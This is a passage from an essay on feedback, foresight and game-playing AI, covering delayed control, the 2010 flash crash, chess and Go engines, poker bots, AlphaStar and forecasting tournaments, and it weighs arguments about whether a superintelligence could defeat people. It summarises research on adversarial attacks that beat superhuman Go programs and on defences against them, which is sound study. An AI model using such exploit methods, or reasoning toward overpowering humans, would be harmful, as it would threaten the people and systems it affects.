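A controller that acts on delayed measurements can create new errors if it corrects too strongly. Suppose a shower is 10 degrees too cold and its thermometer runs a minute late. Once a minute, someone turns the tap to correct the full error shown. The water reaches the right temperature, but the thermometer still shows cold water, so the next turn makes it 10 degrees too hot. The temperature then keeps swinging between 10 degrees too hot and 10 degrees too cold. If the person corrects only half the error each time, the swings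 die away.

*Anticipatory coadaptation of ankle stiffness and sensorimotor gain for standing balance* likewise concludes that people standing upright must respond more gently when their reactions are slower. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) reports that as delays build up, people who operate robots remotely tend instead to misjudge where the robot is and make unnecessary, exaggerated corrections.

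A push that is too gentle lets the pole fall, so caution alone doesn't solve the problem for an unstable system. The range of strengths that work narrows as the delay grows, and at a delay of √(2l/g) it disappears for a controller that uses only position and speed. Leong and Doyle add that suppressing wobbles at one frequency in such a system makes them larger at others. They call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one side of a waterbed raises the other.

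### Fast controllers that respond to one another

So far, λ has been a property of the pole or the plasma. But when several controllers act on the same system, each is part of what the others are trying to control, and together they can create an instability that none would have caused alone.

Control and safety systems sometimes interfere with each other. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a controller that could change its plans during a run and was tested on the TCV tokamak. The controller worked in simulation, but in the experiment the plasma's current changed so quickly that a separate safety system misclassified the change as a disruption and switched off some of the equipment.

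Financial markets contain thousands of such controllers. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now known as the flash crash. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the two regulators that oversee American futures and share trading, bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled prices that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. Chilton (2010), who was a commissioner at the futures regulator, recounts in *Crash Cart* that one firm then started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (bets on the level of the share market) worth more than four billion dollars.

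The program used feedback, but it responded to trading volume, which was a poor guide to demand that day. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. That rule is sensible in a calm market, where high volume means there are plenty of buyers. On 6 May, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts.

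A simplified version of the real trading shows how the loop can run away. If every contract the program sells changes hands ten more times within the minute, the resulting trading volume is eleven times the number of contracts it sold. The program then sells 9 per cent of that volume in the next minute, which is almost exactly as many contracts as before. With a few more resales per contract, its sales would keep growing even without any other trading.

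Fast traders linked the futures to the shares, and the disruption spread to other markets within minutes. Many firms stopped trading, some because their own systems had paused automatically. With so few offers left, some shares sold for as little as one cent.

Every program involved was much faster than a person, and many were probably working as designed. More speed would not have helped, because the instability came from how the programs responded to one another. An automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped the fall in the futures market by halting trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to rise.

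## Chess and Go: playing well without seeing the end of the game

In chess and Go, as in a market, the best action depends on how others will respond. But a player with unlimited computing power could find the best first move by examining every possible continuation. The only obstacle is that the number of continuations grows too quickly with each additional move.

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon estimated the number of possible chess games. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 900 possibilities, which he rounded to 1,000. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which makes 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. A computer that examined a billion billion games per second would need about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years to examine them all.

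The computer scientist John Tromp calculated that Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Chess has only around 10⁴⁵.

With 30 moves to choose from at each turn, a billion positions cover about three moves by each side, and a thousand times as many positions add only one more move by each side. Programs can skip some of this work, because once they find one reply that refutes a move, they don't need to examine the other replies. At best, this doubles the number of moves they can look ahead.

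### Searching a little and estimating the rest

Shannon proposed stopping the search early and scoring the positions it had reached. His formula counted a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small adjustments for weak pawns and for the number of moves available. The program applies the formula at the end of each line searched, then works backwards, assuming that each side chooses the best move for itself.

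A search that stops at the wrong moment can be misleading. If it ends just after a queen takes a pawn, the formula records a gain of one point, even if the opponent can take the queen next. Shannon therefore preferred programs that follow exchanges of pieces to the end and ignore unpromising moves.

Real players combine a limited search of future moves with an imperfect evaluation of the positions those moves lead to. A player that could evaluate every position perfectly would need to look only one move ahead, and one that could search every line of play to the end of the game would not need to evaluate positions along the way.

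### One AlphaZero move

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned its evaluation by playing 44 million games of chess against itself. Given a position, its neural network produces an initial estimate P of the probability that each legal move deserves to be played. It also gives the position a value, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, gives the formula that decides where the program looks next. It adds Q, the average value of the positions the program has reached through a move, to a bonus U for moves that look promising but that it has seldom tried:

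U = cP√(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here c is a constant. In the following invented example, c is 1 and the program has made 100 visits, divided among three moves.

| Move | First impression P | Visits | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

1. The program picks the move with the highest total, which is B.
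2. In the position after B, it picks a reply in the same way, but from the opponent's point of view. It continues down the line until it reaches a position it has not examined before.
3. The network evaluates that position without playing the game out. Suppose the opponent has a strong reply and the value is −0.9.
4. The program includes this value in the average for every move along the line. B's average drops from 0.15 to 0.11.
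5. It returns to step 1. B still has the highest total, so the program looks there again for an answer to the strong reply. If it keeps finding bad positions, its visits shift to A.
6. After hundreds or thousands of visits, it plays the move it has visited most. When the opponent has replied, it searches again from the new position.

The last step makes this a form of replanning. AlphaZero only has to estimate which move gives the best chances from the current position, without predicting how the game will end.

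In DeepMind's 2018 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six, because it was better at choosing which positions to examine and at judging them. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, and Stockfish has since overtaken Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating in April 2026 as 3652 and Leela's as 3444.

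### A network that plays without searching

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess without searching, to find out how far evaluation alone could go. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate each legal move in every position for a twentieth of a second. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken about 24 years to run one at a time. The network learned to predict these evaluations, and in a game it played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

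The model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. It couldn't have done this by memorising positions, because almost every new game soon reaches one that was not in the training data.

Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. On this scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs, and that programs play on in lost positions where people resign. The two ratings also may not be comparable, since most people on the site seldom play programs.

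The network had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves looked certain to win, it could switch between plans without completing any of them, and it sometimes drew or lost. The researchers had Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the network's rating includes a little help from search.

Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that later networks from the Leela project, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), outperform theirs with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes another Leela network that reaches grandmaster level using only its initial ratings of the possible moves.

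These networks still depend on foresight, but little or none of it happens during the game. Ruoss's network learned from judgements that Stockfish made by looking ahead, much as the tokamak controller learned in a simulator. Searching during the game still helps. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's rating was 1992 when it used only its evaluation and 2470 when it searched with 400 visits per move. Leela's rose from 2418 to 2858. With gains that large, each program would be expected to score more than 90 per cent against the version of itself that doesn't search.

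### What human masters see

People search far fewer positions than programs do. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. The grandmasters chose better moves than strong amateurs but didn't clearly look further ahead. They seemed to notice the good moves almost at once. After seeing a position for a few seconds, they could also reconstruct nearly all of it from memory.

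In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds each. The master could put about 16 pieces back correctly from memory, and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember a position as familiar groups of pieces, that they know tens of thousands of these groups, and that the groups also bring good moves to mind.

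The experiment tested memory for positions, not the choice of moves, so it supports the second part of that conclusion only indirectly. Fernand Gobet and Simon found better evidence in 1996, in exhibitions where the world champion Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once. He had a fraction of his usual time for each move but played only about 100 rating points below his normal strength.

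De Groot's finding about depth is less certain. He studied few players and relied mostly on one position, so he could easily have missed a moderate difference in depth between stronger and weaker players. In 2004 Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet used harder positions and found that stronger players did search more moves and look further ahead. Masters probably use recognition to decide where to look, and they calculate when the position requires it.

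### The onlooker and the player

Sotala's analogy with games concerns a player who can't see the end of the game. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) instead imagines watching Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so his best guess for either man is the move he himself thinks best. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn a friend will take, but can predict that they will get there.

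The onlooker and the player are ignorant for different reasons. The onlooker can't predict Kasparov's next move because the onlooker is a weaker player, and a stronger one might guess it. Kasparov can't predict the final position because there are too many possible games to examine. People's inability to foresee how a superintelligence would defeat them is therefore not evidence about whether it could, and a superintelligence might still win without foreseeing the whole contest.

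A strong player also doesn't need to predict exactly which mistakes a weaker one will make. Stockfish beats people, yet McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that versions of it chose the same move as the human player only 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Stockfish is designed to find good moves rather than imitate people, and programs trained on human games match them more often.

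Yudkowsky says his confidence depends on the friend wanting to reach the airport, planning well enough and knowing the city. Intelligence alone doesn't satisfy the last condition, which depends as much on the city as on the driver. Kasparov would have no advantage at roulette, for example. One reader of the essay compared Kasparov to a thermostat. A thermostat lets people predict a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, but only if the heater is powerful enough for the weather.

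An onlooker who expects Kasparov to win can also rely on his long record of victories. A superintelligence would have no such record in a field where nobody had yet seen it act. Anyone who expects it to win there must already believe that the field is more like chess than roulette, which is the point in dispute.

### Why games are easier to learn than most things

AlphaZero could practise on exactly the game it would later play, because the rules of chess are fixed and short enough to program. Its search made no errors about which position would follow each move. The cyclone controller had the same advantage only because its storm was simulated.

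AlphaZero also learned the result of each practice game quickly, and losing did no harm. Played one after another at an hour each, its 44 million games would have taken about 5,000 years. A company that tries a strategy may wait years for the result, and can't return to its starting position if the strategy fails.

Sotala suggests that an AI could learn from written records instead. Ruoss and colleagues did train their network on games people had already played, but Stockfish had evaluated every possible move in each position. Historical records describe what people did and what happened next, but they rarely show what the other options would have led to, and no program can evaluate political options the way Stockfish evaluates chess moves.

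Chess players, unlike poker players, can also see the full state of the game. These advantages make games like chess a favourable case for Sotala's argument. Such games show that an agent can act extremely well without seeing far ahead, but not that it could learn to do so as easily in other domains.

### Starting without a piece

Equal positions are a limited test, because an agent in the real world may start with far less money or equipment than its opponents. Chess players can measure how much skill makes up for such a disadvantage by playing odds games, in which the stronger player starts without one of the pieces. Since 2024 the Leela project has had versions trained for these games, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers.

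The results in the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), and from Kaufman's posts in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

| Time for each player | Leela's missing piece | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Queen | Players rated above 3000 at this speed on Lichess | 338, 50, 58 |
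| 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 |
| 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Knight | Fabiano Caruana, the world number two | 8, 1, 0 |
| 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |
| 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Rook | 17 players with an average rating of about 2170 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Slow tournament speed | Knight | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 1, 5, 2 |

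Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost blitz matches to the chess engine Leela by 14 to 2 when it started without a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook. He drew a match in which Leela started without its queen and there was even less time on the clock.

A perfect player with an extra rook would never lose, so these results show that humans could play much better. In the slow games at rook odds, played in Jerusalem, nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with more than 90. There is much less room for improvement in games between top programs starting from equal positions. *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026), in the Hindustan Times, reports that the vast majority of these games end in draws.

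Kaufman estimates that people play about 600 rating points better against Leela at rook odds in slow games than in blitz, enough to score about 97 per cent against someone playing at their blitz strength. Leela usually moved within a second or two even in the slow games, so its opponents got most of the benefit of the extra time. The comparison is rough because different people played at each speed. Leela's moves also tend to lead to complicated positions, where careful calculation matters most. Still, such a large difference is hard to explain if masters rely mainly on recognising patterns.

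The weaker side can also learn from practice when it can start a new game after each loss. In 2026 Kaufman offered 300 dollars to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost against Leela, over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. He said his earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped.

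Skill can make up for only a limited loss of material. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2600 if it started without a knight, and about 2400 if it started without a rook. With only a king, Leela could not beat anyone.

### When looking further makes play worse

A chess program that gives odds by starting without its queen will lose if its opponent replies perfectly. Searching further ahead shows more clearly how each trap could fail, so the program has less reason to set one.

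Joshi measured this effect by having Leela play without its queen against a fixed opponent. His modified search explores the opponent's replies normally for a set number of visits, then stops updating the probability it assigns to each one, so the simulated opponent keeps making mistakes that a deeper search would avoid.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
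|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, looking at 25 times as many positions made the program play worse. Its calculations were more accurate, but they assumed a perfect opponent, and the real one wasn't perfect. When the search used a more realistic model of the opponent, the program kept improving as it searched further. Better foresight therefore helps an agent only if its model of the other side is good enough.

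Playing to exploit an opponent's mistakes leaves a player open to exploitation too. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random can't be exploited but also can't take advantage of an opponent's habits. Doing so requires departing from random choice, which creates habits the opponent can exploit.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

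Programs designed to play perfectly can still have exploitable habits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use the copy's network to predict its replies. Although the attacker loses to human amateurs, it eventually won 97 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than the roughly 64 needed for superhuman play.

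In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lets the Go program KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can easily see the threat, and one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to beat several superhuman programs this way without a computer's help. A version of the attack worked even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

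KataGo lost even though it got feedback on the whole board every turn and could respond to it. To correct an error, it would first have to detect that it was losing, and it relies on its evaluation for that. When the evaluation rates a doomed group as safe, the program detects no error, and checking the board more often with the same evaluation doesn't help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added the first, practice games that began from ring positions. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the old type caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each program, which searched 65,536 positions per move.

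| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

All three attackers used new versions of the ring. The differences between the versions look minor to people, but what the programs had learned about one did not carry over reliably to the next. Another attacker used a different trick, getting KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones for no reason. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

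The defences did work well against attacks that the programs had trained on, and they made new attacks harder to find. After the nine rounds, one fresh attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining the old and new types substantially reduced the original attack's success rate from about 70 per cent. Tseng and colleagues note that this hybrid is still vulnerable to some ring positions.

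Being far better than people on average doesn't protect a program from a weak opponent who knows where it fails. A superintelligence might have similar blind spots, but people could not count on finding them in time. The attackers needed vast numbers of practice games against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while someone is still trying to exploit it, which would remove that advantage.

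## Poker and StarCraft: hidden information and a running clock

Chess and Go players can see every piece, and the position doesn't change while they think. Poker players can't see each other's cards. In the video game StarCraft II, players see only part of the map, and play continues while they think.

### How often to bluff

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. The dealer turns up to five shared cards face up in stages, and the players bet at each stage. Suppose a player needs the last card to be a heart to complete a flush. Nine of the 46 cards they haven't seen are hearts, so the chance is about 20 per cent. No intelligence could predict the card any better, because nothing at the table reveals the order of the deck. An opponent could hold any of 1,035 pairs of cards. The opponent's bets give some clues, but they may be bluffs.

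Players can protect themselves with a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability instead of always choosing the same one. The simplest example is choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability, which breaks even on average, even against an opponent who knows the strategy.

A simplified poker game shows how this works. Two players each put 50 dollars into the pot. In 40 per cent of hands the first player holds cards that are certain to win, and in the rest, cards that are certain to lose. The first player can bet another 100 dollars or give up the pot. The opponent doesn't know which cards the first player holds, and responds to a bet by either matching it (calling) or giving up the pot (folding). The first player always bets with winning cards, and the table gives their average result over 100 hands.

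| Bluffs with a losing hand | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −$1,000 | +$3,000 |
| One time in three | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Always | +$5,000 | −$3,000 |

A player who bluffs one time in three makes an average of 1,000 dollars over 100 hands, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent always calls, the player loses 60 of the hands. But the 40 wins bring in 150 dollars each, and 40 of the losses cost only 50. Because of luck, the player would still be behind against this opponent about one time in five after 100 hands, but less than one time in 200 after 1,000 hands.

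Game theorists call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium when no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If two players take turns in each seat and one's gain is the other's loss, a player using an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average. But against someone who always folds, constant bluffing would earn five times as much as the equilibrium strategy, until the opponent noticed and began to call.

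### Pluribus

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program for six-player Texas hold'em. Pluribus first computed a rough strategy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself.

1. All the copies begin by playing at random.
2. In each practice hand, the program reviews one player's decisions. It knows every copy's strategy, so it can calculate how much better or worse each alternative would have done.
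3. It adds the difference to a running total for that alternative, known as its regret.
4. In later hands, it chooses actions with higher regret more often.

This took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 on rented computers. To keep the calculation manageable, the program treated similar hands as identical and considered no more than 14 bet sizes at a time.

During a game, Pluribus mostly follows this rough strategy in the first round of betting. After that, it searches for a better one but looks only a short way ahead. The kind of search that chess programs use would fail here, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If a program assumes that its opponent will choose at random, every option looks equally good, so it may settle on rock every time. A real opponent would then switch to paper. Pluribus instead assumes that each player can choose among four strategies beyond the point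 where its search stops: the rough strategy, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. It does this so that a predictable strategy does badly against at least one of them.

Before acting, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding. If it made large bets only with its best hands, its opponents would know to fold.

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals who had each won more than a million dollars at poker, with five of them playing at a time. After a correction that removes some of the luck, Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet, so with a $100 blind this would be $4.80 per hand. Brown and Sandholm consider that a very high rate against players this good. The standard error was 0.025, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about zero and twice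 the measured rate. In a second experiment, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and Pluribus came out ahead again.

Pluribus used feedback within each hand, planning again after new bets and cards, but it learned nothing from one hand to the next. It therefore didn't adapt to its opponents' habits, although they could study its play for 12 days. It won mainly because its strategy had few weaknesses for them to find, whereas Sotala's expert wins by adapting better than the opponent.

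The guarantee against losing on average doesn't extend to six players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several people each choose a point on a ring and try to be as far from the others as possible. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but the evenly spaced points can start anywhere on the ring, so players who choose their equilibria separately will probably end up unevenly spaced. With no such guarantee, the evidence that Pluribus plays well with six players comes from its results.

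Knowing a lot about poker is not enough to play as well as a specialized program. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for two-player poker that approximates an equilibrium strategy and beat a former computer champion by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested language models against it. Detailed written rules roughly halved the models' losses, but GPT-5.5 still lost 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

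### AlphaStar's first matches

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Every kind of army is weak against some other kind, as in rock-paper-scissors, and players must send out scouts to learn what an opponent is doing. A typical game lasts about ten minutes, and Scientific American reports that professionals make more than 300 actions per minute.

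Google DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games. DeepMind then trained many versions of it against one another. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat each of two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, five games to nil, although Wünsch wasn't playing the alien race he normally uses.

Critics objected that AlphaStar had won through superhuman speed and precision. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the results, credits better decisions. It notes that AlphaStar took fewer actions per minute than either human opponent and reacted in 350 milliseconds on average. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined when the fastest actions occurred.

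| Actions per minute | AlphaStar | Human professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the matches | 277 | 390 (Komincz) |
| Fastest five seconds of the second game against Komincz | 495 | 615 (Komincz) |
| Usual peak during combat | Nearly 500 or more | 200 to 350 |

Komincz's actions per minute peaked early in the game, when he was rapidly switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's peaked in battle, when it was giving each unit precise commands. In every win against Komincz, AlphaStar had a five-second burst of nearly 500 actions per minute or more. Korzekwa found no clear case of a person fighting that fast. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, whereas people have to move a camera around.

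Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he found this harder to establish than many critics assumed. DeepMind's average action rates don't rule this out, because a few seconds of combat can decide a game. DeepMind later added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human player's.

But speed alone had never been enough to beat strong players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that some earlier programs took tens of thousands of actions per minute, yet none had beaten even strong amateurs. AlphaStar also needed good strategy to get its army into battles that fast control could win.

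### The slower version

For the next test, DeepMind made AlphaStar view the game through a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, though the game can count one such action as up to three. AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw. It also decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice a surprise. Wünsch, who had joined the research team, judged these conditions fair.

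This version played anonymously online and ranked above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 players on the European server. Its ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, compared with 6,336 for Wünsch. By the game's rating formula, AlphaStar would be expected to win about 46 per cent of games against him with its best race and 19 per cent with its worst, so it was no longer better than the best human players.

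The fall from 5–0 wins suggests that speed had helped a great deal, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The later version also had to use the camera and play all three races on four maps, whereas the earlier one had played one race on one map.

To isolate the effect of speed, Vinyals and colleagues ran a simplified experiment in which they trained versions of AlphaStar with different limits on how fast they could act. Tighter limits made AlphaStar worse, but surprisingly, looser limits did too. The researchers suggest that the faster versions may have spent their training perfecting control in battle instead of learning varied strategies. If so, speed can make up for poor strategy, but it can also keep a system from learning good strategy.

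Fast reactions also didn't help AlphaStar when it failed to recognise its own mistakes. An early version with a camera, which had trained for only a week, lost to Komincz when he found a flaw in how it managed its units. In online games that players attributed to AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw it trap itself in its own base with buildings and persist with tactics that weren't working. In DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019), Komincz says he can still spot weaknesses in the restricted version. Because that version played anonymously, the test didn't show whether people could learn to exploit those weaknesses.

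### Winning without extra moves

A program has since beaten the best human players at a real-time game in which it can't act more often than they do. In Generals.io, two players move armies around a grid, much of which they can't see, and try to capture each other's base. Each player gets one move every half-second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained for a week on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, running on a laptop and without searching ahead.

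A scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each player has, which gives clues about what the opponent is doing out of sight. One part of the network seems to track where the enemy base could be. After the armies had met but before the base was visible, this part focused on the correct block of nine squares 32 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess.

Making more moves can't explain these wins, but speed may still have helped. The program can study the whole board before every move, while half a second gives a person very little time to do so.

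Stratego has no such time pressure. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's identity becomes known only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em, so a program can't consider each one as Pluribus does. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's DeepNash reached the top three on an online platform in 2022, but the best human players were still stronger.

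Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) overtook them with a program called Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. One of its networks learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from practice games where the answers were available. During a real game, Ataraxos generates many plausible arrangements of those pieces, tries possible moves against each, and shifts towards the moves that do well across them.

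Ataraxos won 15 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, drew four and lost one. The games took place over three weeks so that he could look for weaknesses, and he knew it would not adapt to him. Training the program cost only a few thousand dollars. Faster reactions can't explain its success, which shows that people had been playing well below the best possible level even with so much information hidden.

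### Practice without consequences

Hidden information and time pressure make these games more like business or war than chess is, but like AlphaZero, the programs still had fixed rules and could lose practice games without harm. When StarCraft's publisher changed the set of maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's online test, DeepMind had the program play only on the four maps kept from the old set instead of retraining it.

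The programs could also practise far more than any person. Some AlphaStar versions that played in 2018 had up to 200 years of experience each, and the Generals.io simulator can run more than 40 million turns per second. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to help with practical problems where people can build a fast and accurate simulator, but nobody has one for a war or a new market.

When the stakes are real, a mixed strategy pays off only for a player who can afford to keep playing. In the simplified poker game, a player who has only 150 dollars and bluffs one time in three has a one in five chance of losing all of it on the first hand if the opponent always calls. That player may run out of money before the wins and losses average out.

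## Wars, elections and lives: forecasting human events

People who forecast wars and elections have no simulator to practise in and must learn from a past that happened only once. They face all four obstacles to forecasting. The last applies because the people in the forecast may read it and respond.

### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* To score such forecasts, Tetlock spent nearly twenty years collecting about 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made their living by advising or commenting on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's political freedom increasing, decreasing or staying about the same.

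On average, the experts did no better than someone who gave each outcome an equal chance. On long-term political questions, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Confident pundits did worst, according to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*. Experts who drew on many ideas did somewhat better than those who explained everything with a single idea. But Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts reaching about five years ahead.

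### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence services, began a series of forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The volunteers gave probabilities on precisely worded questions with deadlines, such as whether Greece would remain in the EU through 1 June 2012, and could revise them until the question closed. The project assigned people at random to work alone or in teams, with or without training. After the first year it put the top 2 per cent, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

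The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that a president will fall and 20 per cent that he will stay. If he falls, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)², or 0.08. If he stays, it is 1.28. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will average 0.32, not zero, on events that have an 80 per cent chance of happening.

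Sotala reports that superforecasters scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07. A calibrated forecaster would average 0.37 by giving the more likely outcome about 75 per cent every time, 0.25 by giving it 85 per cent, and 0.07 by giving it 96 per cent. Some of the first-year gap must have been luck, because the project chose the superforecasters afterwards from that year's best performers. But if the gap had been only luck, their scores would have moved back towards the average in the second year, and they improved instead. How much they improved is harder to say, because the second year had different questions.

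Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than other forecasters were 100 days ahead. They were better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't at 300 days than the others were at 60, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Ordinary forecasters were therefore well short of the accuracy that was possible at 100 days.

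Much of the method was patient research. One superforecaster, Bill Flack, had to estimate whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison.

1. He first asked whether anyone could still detect polonium after so many years, since it decays quickly. He read up on the science and decided that they could.
2. He listed the ways it could have got there. Israel might have poisoned Arafat, Palestinian enemies might have done so, or someone might have contaminated the remains later to incriminate Israel.
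3. He noted that two European teams were testing, and that one positive result would be enough.

Each extra way the answer could be "yes" raised the probability. Someone who asked only whether Israel would have killed Arafat would have missed most of them.

### Where skill can develop

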